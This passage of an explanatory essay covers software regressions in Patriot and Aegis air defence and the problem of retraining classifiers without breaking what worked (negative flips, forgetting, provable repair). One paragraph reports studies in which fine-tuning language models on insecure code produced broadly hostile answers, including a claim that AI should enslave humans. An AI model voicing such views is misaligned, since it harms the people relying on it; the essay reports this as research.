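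### From PDB-6 to PDB-8

Much less public information is available on the releases after 2003. It comes mostly from yearly entries by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees weapons trials. The entries for fiscal years 2006, 2007 and 2009 share the title *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. They usually show whether performance rose or fell, with the amounts left to classified reports.

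The 2006 entry describes a correction that seems to have worked. In one flight test, three missile and launcher problems caused three failures to intercept the target. Engineers modified the software in the missiles and the ground system, and the problems did not appear when the Army repeated the test. One clean repeat would be weak evidence that an intermittent fault was gone, but this sequence of failure, patch and clean retest is what defenders of hand-written code have in mind.

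The same entry also shows that a worse test result does not necessarily mean the code got worse. During PDB-6's developmental tests, which a weapon's developers run before ordinary crews try it, a Patriot battery had a critical failure every 7.8 hours on average, about two and a half times as often as in 2002. The radar was the main contributor, and the entry does not attribute the failures to the new software.

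PDB-6 was supposed to address the faults behind the 2003 shootdowns. When soldiers used it in an operational test in 2006, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' side of the test. His examples of those conditions are dropped tracks, tracks matched wrongly between sensors, and lost network connections. The 2007 entry, which does not mention shootdowns, records "mixed performance" against cruise missiles and aircraft, and a marked improvement since 2002 in how well Patriot worked with other air defence systems.

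Neither source gives the number of shootdowns, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether PDB-6 made them rarer. Patriot had made the same kinds of mistake before the change, so Hawley's evidence does not show a regression. It does show that people with access to the classified inquiries worked on readable code for several years without removing a known problem.

PDB-6.5, the next release, also had trouble telling targets apart. In ground tests in late 2008, Patriot met most of its objectives, but the 2009 entry lists incidents in which it misclassified targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked. It also sometimes fired too many interceptors. The entry doesn't compare these errors with those of PDB-6, so they may have already existed in that release.

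The operational test of PDB-6.5, which ended in July 2010, gives better evidence about locality. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* entry for 2010 reports that Patriot improved against some types of threat and got worse against others, even though the software changes were smaller than planners had expected in 2004. DOT&E had agreed to a shorter test because of the smaller changes.

The change in the software may not explain all the losses. The PDB-6 test could simulate the air battle for only one battery at a time, while the PDB-6.5 test linked two. A more realistic test can expose a weakness that was already there. Engineers may also have accepted some losses in exchange for gains elsewhere. The public summaries do not distinguish deliberate trade-offs from accidental losses.

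The pattern appeared again with PDB-7. DOT&E's 2013 *Patriot* entry reports that PDB-7 performed better than PDB-6.5 against some threats and worse against others, with the details classified. It attributes some of the lost performance not to the code but to procedures for engaging certain threats, which the Army had written without first testing them thoroughly.

PDB-8 is the clearest public case of a regression in Patriot. It was meant partly to improve Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF. But in developmental tests in 2015 and 2016, the new software sent too many IFF queries, and its IFF performed worse than PDB-7's, according to DOT&E's *Patriot* entry for 2016. Testers blamed how engineers had implemented IFF in the new release. The Army revised the software and planned to verify the fix in the operational test.

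That operational test ended in November 2017. DOT&E's *PAC-3*, the entry for 2018, judged PDB-8's effectiveness comparable to or better than PDB-7's, but gives no separate result for IFF. The fix probably worked, since the Army went on to field PDB-8, but the public evidence is an overall judgment on a release that changed many other things. PDB-8 was also meant to "mitigate false tracks", a problem Patriot crews had reported before the F/A-18 shootdown. DOT&E does not say whether the false tracks of 2016 had the same cause as those of 2003.

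The operational tests of PDB-6, PDB-7 and PDB-8 all included regression testing, in which testers repeat trials after a change to check that what used to work still does. DOT&E's *PAC-3* entry for 2017 lists two rounds of it for PDB-8, each spread over two months. This testing, especially the second round, indicates that the Army expects changes to hand-written code to cause problems beyond the parts engineers meant to change.

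### Faults in the crews

Poor training affected every one of these operational tests. According to Hawley, the test unit for the PDB-6 trial completed its scheduled training events but did not reach its performance goals, and testers then rewrote many of the test events to work around what the soldiers could not do. When a badly trained crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, testers can't easily tell how much of the error came from the software. Good results are also hard to interpret, because easier test events can hide a fault in the code.

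The PDB-7 test had a similar problem. The Army had moved many experienced operators to units about to deploy, which left the test unit with many beginners and a wide spread of skill. A fair comparison between PDB-7 and PDB-6.5 would need crews of similar ability, and the test may not have had them.

Software changes can also cause crew errors. PDB-6 increased the workload of some operators and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By PDB-6.5, DOT&E judged that the system had become too complex for its operators. PDB-8 brought new problems in how people and the system worked together. A new display or an extra step can lead an operator to mishandle a situation that he or she used to handle well, even if every calculation is still correct. This is also a regression, but engineers will not find it by comparing the old and new code. A similar problem arose in 2003,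 when a change in practice gave a second meaning to the familiar order to bring launchers from standby to ready.

The Army found it easier to demand repairs to equipment than to training. When a test exposes a defect in the equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and an evaluator follows its progress. The evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training about their problems but had no authority to make them respond. Hawley also describes "enormous pressure" to support the release of PDB-6 on the promise of fixing its problems later. He writes that the request for release mostly ignored the human performance and training problems.

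### USS Gettysburg

Later reports attributed the F-15E losses over Kuwait in March 2026 to a Kuwaiti fighter, so they are little evidence about Patriot. The Navy's Aegis system provides a more useful recent case. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

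The ship had been having trouble with two systems that should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks, had worked badly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). IFF had several intermittent faults, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The IFF display was sometimes out of date or failed to show Mode 5 replies, and the system sometimes did not match IFF replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data from several ships.

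With these systems failing, the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The watch team then concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. In the Tornado case, by contrast, Patriot itself displayed the missile symbol. A working IFF display might have helped the Gettysburg, but tighter criteria for recognising a missile would not have if the label came from its crew.

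The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing, because reports of the faults had not been passed properly up the chain of command. The ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its officers had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. A helicopter landing had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired. Even so, investigators thought that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

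Official and press accounts differ widely on how much the software mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention software. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, yet lists the IFF malfunction among the causes of the misidentification. The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, considered both the equipment and the crew deficient. This reading is the most convincing, because the equipment faults removed evidence that the jets were friendly and the crew fired without noticing that the evidence was missing.

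A senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had invested more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Another officer said the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers, and that contractors were fixing the software. He also said a number of faults in the Aegis code posed some risk to crews in combat. TWZ gives no breakdown of the $55 million, so some of it may have gone to faults unrelated to the Gettysburg. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

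No public test result shows whether the IFF correction works. Defense News (2022) reported that the Gettysburg had been receiving the Baseline 9 version of Aegis during a long overhaul. In the fiscal year before the shootdown, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* found too little data to judge how effective the Baseline 9 series was. It also noted concerns about the stability of the software in the display system and the ship's main radar. A year later, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for 2025 repeated both points for the series as a whole, and its assessment of one newer variant was classified. In March 2025, a test on another cruiser, USS Chosin, revealed performance problems in Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability. The entry does not mention the Gettysburg or the IFF fix. The Navy expects to finish testing in fiscal 2027, and the resulting report will also be classified.

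The published accounts also don't say when the IFF fault entered the software. If an earlier upgrade introduced it, it was a regression that reached ships across the fleet. If it had been there from the start, it was an ordinary defect that heavy combat exposed.

### Ding's argument about acquisition

Faults of this kind often survive for years after someone has noticed them. In *Machine Failing*, Ding attributes this to the way armed forces buy software. He sets his argument against two older theories. Normal accidents theory treats accidents as unavoidable in very complex, tightly coupled systems, where a small fault spreads faster than people can respond. Theorists of high reliability organisations reply that an experienced organisation that learns from its failures can run dangerous technology safely. Ding thinks both theories begin too late because they neglect the choices that officials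 and contractors make before a system enters service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

Military software projects usually follow a "waterfall" model. Officials set the requirements first, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it near the end. Ding argues that this order leads to accidents in three ways. It produces confusing controls, because the people who will use them have little say in the design. It leaves dangers undiscovered, because developers do not know how crews will use the system. And when operators find a danger, the design is too expensive to change by then. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

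Ding recommends building software in short cycles, with operators involved from the start. He argues that software built this way reduced the risks in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, one of his four cases.

Ding also uses Dhahran as an example, but the evidence supports only part of his argument. He says the correction arrived late because specialists doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, and so did not give the correction priority. Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport caused the delay. Both explanations may be true, because specialists who thought the danger remote had less reason to push for space on an aircraft. GAO's evidence does support Ding's claim that the developers did not know how crews were using Patriot.

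But the project office modified the Dhahran software six times during the conflict, partly in response to crews' reports. That is close to the process Ding recommends, and unlike a slow waterfall. If Skeel is right, one of the changes that adapted Patriot to ballistic missiles created the mismatch between the two clock times. Short cycles bring corrections to crews sooner, but they also give programmers more chances to introduce errors and less time to notice them. Each installation during the war also put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

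Ding's theory is therefore better at explaining why known faults persist than why corrections cause new ones. According to Skeel, the failure at Dhahran occurred because about half a dozen places in the program needed the same change and some did not get it. A programmer could have searched the code for every place that converted the clock time and checked each one.

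## Why retraining a classifier can break what worked

Engineers have no such list of places to check in a learned classifier. They correct it indirectly, by changing the examples and using a training program to search for weights that fit the new set better.

### From a failure to a new version

To correct a network that has labeled a friendly aircraft a missile, its makers first need the exact measurements it received, because its output depended on them. Witness accounts cannot replace this data. If no recorder was working, as on the night the F/A-18 was lost, the makers cannot proceed with the correction.

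Next, someone has to label the case, which would have been easy for the Tornado but perhaps harder for the F/A-18. If radar interference created the F/A-18's track, engineers might have needed a new category for false tracks, which is a bigger change than adding one example.

Engineers then add the case to the training data. A single example among a million has almost no influence on the model, so they usually add similar tracks from the archives or simulated variations of the recorded track. They may also give each of these more weight in training than an ordinary example.

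The training program then adjusts the weights again to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move further from the labels. An ordinary loss doesn't compare the new network with the old one, so new weights that fix ten errors and cause nine equally bad ones still lower the loss.

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so each run produces a different network. Finally, the engineers choose one, tending to pick the network with the highest accuracy on data they kept out of training, but accuracy does not show which cases a network gets right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test photographs, yet they differed on 10.4 percent. If the differences split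 evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on about 5 percent of the photographs and gain nothing in accuracy.

Engineers can reduce this randomness by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train from the old weights. Full retraining fits a fresh network to both the old and new examples. Fine-tuning can also use all the examples, but the quickest correction is to fine-tune on the new cases alone. The loss then leaves out the old examples, so training does nothing to preserve the network's earlier answers.

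### One aircraft and two measurements

The earlier toy classifier missed a real missile after retraining corrected its error on one aircraft. With an adjustable constant added, the same kind of classifier shows how far such damage can spread. From a track's speed, x1, and steepness of descent, x2, each again between 0 and 1, it calculates:

score = x1 + x2 − 1.5

The classifier multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight of 1, adds a constant of −1.5, and labels the object a missile if the resulting score is positive. Retraining can adjust both weights and the constant. A friendly aircraft with inputs (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the classifier wrongly labels it a missile.

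Engineers fine-tune on that aircraft alone until it scores −0.05. Many combinations of weights would do this. The smallest change, measured by adding up the squares of the three adjustments, shifts each number in proportion to the value it multiplies: 0.9, 0.8 and 1. The score has to fall by 0.25, and the squares of those values add up to 2.45. Each number therefore falls by 0.25/2.45, or about 0.102, times the value it multiplies. The result is:

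score = 0.908 x1 + 0.918 x2 − 1.602

A real missile at (0.8, 0.85) used to score 0.15. It now scores about −0.095, and the classifier misses it. Its score fell almost as far as the aircraft's because the two have almost the same measurements.

The damage also extends well beyond near neighbours. Although the correction changes the weights very little, it lowers the score of every possible track by at least 0.10. The share of all combinations of speed and steepness that the classifier labels as missiles falls from 12.5 percent to 3 percent.

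The obvious remedy is to put the missile in the training data as well. Suppose the engineers go back to the original weights and look for the smallest change that gives the aircraft a score of −0.05 and the missile a score of 0.05. The weights become −0.122 and 1.756, and the constant becomes −1.344. Speed now counts slightly against an object being a missile. Two other tracks show the effect:

| Track | Original score | Corrected on the aircraft alone | Corrected on the aircraft and missile A |
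|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft A (0.9, 0.8) | 0.20, wrong | −0.05, right | −0.05, right |
| Missile A (0.8, 0.85) | 0.15, right | −0.095, wrong | 0.05, right |
| Missile B (1.0, 0.8) | 0.30, right | 0.04, right | −0.06, wrong |
| Friendly aircraft B (0.2, 0.9) | −0.40, right | −0.59, right | 0.21, wrong |

After the second correction, the classifier still labels the missile in the training data correctly, but it misses another missile and labels a slow, steeply descending friendly aircraft as a missile. The engineers could add those two tracks to the training data, and some straight boundary would classify all four tracks correctly. But if there were also a missile at (0.9, 0.75), aircraft A would lie in the middle of three missiles, and no straight boundary could separate it from them.

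A large network can learn an exception for the aircraft, but the exception may be too narrow or too broad. If it covers only the recorded track, it may not cover the next aircraft with a broken transponder if that one descends slightly more steeply. If it is too broad, it may include real missiles. People who write rules by hand face the same choice, but they can read the limits they have set.

### Catastrophic forgetting

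Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a network on new material destroys much of what it could do before. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines it formally as a loss on tasks outside the new training data that is far higher after fine-tuning than before.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When they repeated the experiment with examples of the old tasks mixed into the new training, a method called replay, the forgetting disappeared.

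Replay trains the network to minimise the loss on the new examples plus a constant, λ, times a loss on the old ones. In the version that worked best, the loss on the old examples measures how far the network's outputs on them differ from those before the update. A larger λ discourages changes to the old behaviour more strongly.

Replay also makes faster corrections possible. Small adjustments at each training step cause less forgetting but require many more steps. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed large adjustments without much forgetting. Changing fewer weights prevented forgetting less reliably. They tried LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model taught mathematics with LoRA learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

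Even replay fails when a network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on so much English and Spanish text that it had little spare capacity, and further training could then improve its Spanish only by making its English worse. This matters for weapons because computers in the field have limited power and time, which favours small networks.

Replay needs old training examples. A language model can generate its own, and Marek and colleagues found these about as good as the real ones. A track classifier outputs labels, not tracks, so its makers have to keep the original recordings. A contractor who built the classifier from scratch could do that, but one who started from another company's pretrained model might never have had them. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) notes that the original data of such models is rarely accessible. The paper also found that repairing the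 affected weights after training recovered less than 5 percent of what a language model had forgotten, so protection has to be applied during training.

### Negative flips

Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with average losses and accuracies. An average can stay level or rise while individual cases go wrong. Researchers call a regression on a single input a negative flip. Yan and colleagues defined the negative flip rate as:

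negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all test cases)

Suppose engineers test an old and a new classifier on the same 10,000 tracks. The old one gets 9,000 right. The new one corrects 300 of the old errors but gets 200 tracks wrong that the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 2 percent. Accuracy rises from 90 to 91 percent. Someone who sees only the accuracies cannot tell this update from one that corrected 100 errors and made no new ones.

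Some researchers divide instead by the number of cases the old model got right, as Sheng and Lu (2026) do in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In this example, that gives 200 out of 9,000, or 2.2 percent. The two rates differ more when the old model is less accurate, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

The rate also gives every case equal weight. If 500 of the 10,000 tracks are real missiles and all 200 flips are among them, the new version has started to miss two in every five missiles, yet the overall rate is still 2 percent. A weapon's makers would need separate rates for missiles, friendly aircraft and any other category where an error could kill someone.

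Flips are common in ordinary updates. Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The two versions had error rates of 30.2 and 30.3 percent, with a negative flip rate of 6.44 percent. Replacing the small network with a larger one reduced the error rate to 25.9 percent, but 4.89 percent of the photographs still went from right to wrong. Doubling the number of training examples, which is closer to what engineers do after a failure, reduced the error rate from 28.6 to 23.7 percent, with a negative flip rate of 3.98 percent.

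Starting from the old weights does not eliminate negative flips either. Yan and colleagues found them after fine-tuning old models on enlarged data. They also found flips among the photographs that the new network had trained on, so training on a case does not guarantee that the new version will handle it correctly.

### Ways to reduce them

Yan and colleagues use "positive-congruent training" for any method that tries to reduce both errors and negative flips, which are examples the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the loss when the new network's outputs differ from the old one's, and the penalty is heavier on examples the old network got right. On ImageNet, it cut negative flips between two trainings of the same network from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose very slightly. With an equal penalty on all examples,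 flips fell only to 3.90 percent. Quadrupling the extra weight that the best run put on examples the old network got right raised flips to 6.94 percent and the error rate to 33.6 percent.

When an update is meant to fix the old network's mistake, a penalty for departing from that network works against the fix. Engineers would have to exempt the failure, and probably similar cases, from the penalty, and so decide in advance which cases the correction should cover.

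An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Averaging cancels many of the networks' individual quirks, so two ensembles disagree less than two single networks do. With 16 small networks in each ensemble, Yan and colleagues measured 1.70 percent negative flips. The rate kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. But the ensemble has to run 16 networks for every decision, and a battery's computer may not be fast enough.

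Weight interpolation gives a single network. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned an old text classifier on its old and new examples together and then mixed the two sets of weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Setting α to 0 gives the new network, and setting it to 1 gives the old one. Engineers can try values in between without training again. On requests to a voice assistant, adding 500 training examples to the original 1,000 raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.4 percent. Full retraining caused 3.3 percent negative flips, fine-tuning from the old weights caused 2.8 percent, and interpolation caused 1.4 percent at the same accuracy as full retraining. The new network must be trained starting from the old one's weights, because Schumann and colleagues found a region of poor accuracy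 between the old weights and those of a separately retrained network.

Interpolation can also undo the correction. In the two-measurement example, a mixture of the original weights and those fitted to the aircraft alone classifies the aircraft correctly only if α is below 0.2, and missile A only if α is above about 0.39, so no mixture classifies both correctly. Schumann and colleagues wanted better overall accuracy, so they could accept the return of some old errors, but the makers of a weapon that has just shot down an aircraft could not accept the return of the error that caused it.

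Updates that add categories cause more flips, because the new categories compete with the old ones for the same inputs. This would apply to an air defence classifier that had to learn a new type of drone, or a category for false tracks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to protect the old categories' margins, which are the gaps between the score of the right category and the highest score of any other. The method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of new categories during training and removes it when the network goes into use, so a new category needs stronger evidence to beat an old one. To keep the network from performing poorly on the new categories, the method also has it learn from a separate network trained normally on all the categories.

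The measured rates for single networks, without and with these methods, were:

| Update | Test data | Negative flips, ordinary retraining | Negative flips, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random start | ImageNet photographs | 6.44% | 2.35% (focal distillation, Yan and colleagues) |
| Twice as many examples | ImageNet photographs | 3.98% | 2.85% (focal distillation, Yan and colleagues) |
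| 500 more examples | Voice assistant requests (MASSIVE) | 3.3% | 1.4% (interpolation, Schumann and colleagues) |
| 300 more examples | Banking questions (Banking77) | 3.0% | 0.8% (interpolation, Schumann and colleagues) |
| 180 more examples | News articles (AG News) | 3.4% | 1.5% (interpolation, Schumann and colleagues) |
| More categories | ImageNet photographs | 9.15% | 6.02% (margin preservation, Ricci and colleagues) |
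| More categories | Small photographs (CIFAR100) | 14.04% | 9.26% (margin preservation, Ricci and colleagues) |

Schumann and colleagues reduced flips further by averaging the weights of 16 new networks before mixing in the old weights. The flip rate fell to 0.7 percent on the voice assistant requests and 0.6 percent on the banking questions, still with only one network to run. They trained on collections of no more than 1,500 examples, and a classifier trained on millions might change less when engineers add a few hundred. Nobody has published comparable figures for radar tracks.

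None of the methods reduced the negative flip rate to zero. Even a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 newly mishandled tracks in 10,000. Engineers could instead set a limit in advance. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), one line of research starts with such a limit, requiring a negative flip rate of zero or below a stated figure, but then replaces it with a penalty during training. A penalty discourages flips but doesn't rule them out. In a separate line of work, researchers calculate a change to the network and prove that it corrects particular inputs.

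### Updates to language models

Large language models are a current example of the problem, since developers update them often and with great effort. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 30 combinations of model and further training on 12 public sets of questions. They counted answers that went from right to wrong (negative flips) separately from those that went from wrong to right, and corrected for lucky guesses. Without this correction, two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25 percent negative flips, even though neither knew the answers.

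The results were better than laboratory work on forgetting would suggest. Most forgetting was low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Mathematics and logic often improved considerably, while knowledge of facts and culture suffered most. Some of the apparent loss may have come from difficulty extracting answers, since a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with computer code. Merging the weights of different models did not reliably help, so the success of interpolation in small text classifiers may not carry over.

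Sheng and Lu compared old and new released versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The new versions were more accurate on average. But when asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, one old model correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8 percent.

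Sheng and Lu also tested whether anything measurable while a model is running could predict a flip, so that an operator might send doubtful cases back to the old version. The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on general multiple-choice questions, where they clustered among its low-confidence answers. On the programming problems it did little better than chance. Other signals worked for some tasks and some updates, but none worked for all. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model, they sometimes lost as many of the new model's correct answers as they recovered from the old one. In a corrected weapon, this fallback would also mean relying on the version that shot down the aircraft.

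Retraining can have side effects other than lost accuracy. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, up from none before fine-tuning. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. A test set that covered only programming would not have revealed this change.

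The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of unwanted behaviour outside the subject of the training. They scored each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The most affected model had also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. The least affected model may have changed little because its unusual design prevented the fine-tuning method from reaching much of the network.

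These experiments are a limited warning for a track classifier, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels and so cannot express hostile opinions. The training data was also deliberately bad. When Betley and colleagues used secure code instead, the effect did not appear, and Domingues and colleagues found almost none with good answers to the same prompts. Retraining a classifier on accurately labeled failures is more like these harmless cases. The finding applies directly to any weapon that uses a language model to interpret orders or suggest plans, because people would have to test the model on far more than the task they had corrected.

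### Too few failures

Image and text researchers can usually collect hundreds of new examples, but friendly-fire shootdowns are rare, so there are few to train on. If a classifier makes one serious error per million tracks, a million recorded tracks contain about one example.

Suppose engineers have two recorded failures and a million ordinary tracks. If every track counts equally, the failures carry about two millionths of the weight in the average loss and can have almost no effect on training. Engineers would have to count each failure 100,000 times to give the pair one-sixth of the total weight. The network might then memorise the two recordings without learning what they have in common, or shift its boundary so far that it misses real missiles.

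Simulating variations of a failure provides more examples, but engineers have to decide what to vary. For the Tornado, they could vary the speed, height and angle of descent of an aircraft with a dead transponder. For the F/A-18, they would have to simulate interference between several radars, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks even on the real equipment. If engineers simulate the wrong cause, the network learns to handle a failure that does not occur.

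Engineers also need failures that the network has not trained on, so they can test whether a correction works beyond the failures used in training. If they have only two, they can train on both and have none left for testing, or keep one for testing and train on only the other.

Near misses are the best additional source of training examples. Riggs says the second F/A-18 survived because a battery farther south held its fire. Its track would have been as useful for retraining as one that ended in a launch, and the false tracks that crews saw before the invasion would have been useful in the same way. If every battery recorded every wrong label, and someone later worked out what each object had been, engineers might have dozens of examples instead of two.

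### What armed forces have disclosed

No armed force appears to have publicly reported what happened when it retrained a fielded classifier because of a particular error, though classified cases may well exist. The public examples of retraining concern general improvement or adaptation to new conditions.

The best known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to find objects in drone video. In its first deployment, in late 2017, the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to a press report reposted by UAS Vision. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week of trials the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Neither account gives the number of objects that one version recognised and the next missed, and the team would have had little time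 to count them between versions.

The US Navy has invested in faster updates to the models it uses to find underwater targets. It began working with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in 2022 because of concerns that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, Verdict (2024) reported. Five companies received agreements to build a system for tracking, modifying and redeploying the models. When the Navy needed help against Iranian sea mines, it returned to one of the five, Domino Data Lab, whose main selling point was speed (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*).

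Updating a classifier quickly helps when an enemy changes its mines, but a fast update can still be unsafe. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, warns that models in use lose accuracy as conditions change and must be retrained. It adds that commercial systems for automatic retraining risk a wider range of future errors because they refit the old model to new data without analysing how the data have changed.

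## Repairing a network with a mathematical guarantee

Retraining can make regressions rarer, but engineers still don't know in advance which tracks the new version will get wrong. Network repair aims to improve on this with an algorithm that calculates a change to a trained network and proves that the changed network handles specified inputs correctly. Its inventors want something like a software patch, a small change whose effect an engineer can state.

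*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists four properties that a repair should have. The repair should correct the network's behaviour on every input in a given list of failures (efficacy) and on similar inputs that are not in the list (generalization). It should leave the network's behaviour on dissimilar inputs unchanged (locality). A computer should be able to find the repair in a reasonable time (efficiency).

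Generalization and locality both depend on what counts as similar. Another Tornado on the same approach a day later should count as similar to the one lost in 2003. But a real anti-radiation missile diving at the same angle might have measurements even closer to those of the lost aircraft, and a repair that generalized to it would make the network mistake the missile for a friendly aircraft.

### The smallest change to one layer

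Most of these methods rely on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. As long as the same neurons have positive totals, the network's output follows a linear formula. That formula changes when a neuron switches on or off, so the network divides all possible inputs into regions, with a linear formula for each.

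Normally a weight affects both the slope of the line and the position of the bends, which makes repairs hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by keeping two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other calculates the output, and the repair changes only this copy, one layer at a time. The bends then stay where they were, and the output for any input changes in exact proportion to the change in the layer's weights. This makes finding the smallest change a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The software either finds the smallest change to that layer or proves that no change to it will work.

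Their worked example is a network with a single input. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, and it stays at −1 until the input reaches 2. Suppose that the outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 are wrong. The smallest repair adds 0.6 to one weight and about 1.13 to another:

| Input | Original output | Required output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 to −0.8 | −0.8 |
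| 0.99 | −0.99 | none stated | −1.58 |
| 1.01 | −1 | none stated | −0.46 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 |

The repair meets both requirements but creates a jump in the output. The inputs 0.99 and 1.01 used to give almost the same output and now give very different ones, because the copy that places the bends no longer matches the copy that calculates the output. Fu and Li (2021) criticise the method for such jumps in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. In a weapon, a little noise in the radar measurements could move a track across a jump and change its label.

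Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on a nine-category version of SqueezeNet, a photo classifier with 727,626 weights. It classified 93.6 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6 percent of 752 photographs of a kind that such networks commonly get wrong. The algorithm found a repair for all 752 in seven of the network's ten adjustable layers, proved that no such repair existed in two, and ran out of time on one.

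The best repair took about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones by 5.3 percentage points, a loss called drawdown. Fine-tuning the network until it got all 752 right led to a drawdown of 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The comparison somewhat favors the repair, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same photographs on which they measured the loss. Like any change in accuracy, drawdown can also hide regressions.

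### From listed inputs to whole regions

A weapon's makers would want to correct a whole class of situations, which no list of recorded tracks can fully cover. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore extend their method to polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as line segments and polygons that each contain infinitely many inputs.

The extension works because a straight line stays between two limits if both its ends do. Suppose the one-input network should give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Its only bend in that range is at 1, so the algorithm only has to check the outputs at 0.5, at 1.5, and on either side of 1. Lowering one weight by 0.2 makes the output −0.4 at 0.5, −0.7 at 1.5, and −0.8 on both sides of 1. These are all within the limits, so every output in between is too. With two inputs, the regions are polygons, and the algorithm checks their corners.

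In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network that read handwritten digits well but failed when the images were foggy. The repair guaranteed the right answer for 100 digits at every level of fog between the clear image and the foggy one. On other foggy digits, accuracy rose from 19.5 percent to 62.4 or 65.5 percent, depending on which layer they changed, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 or 5.9 points.

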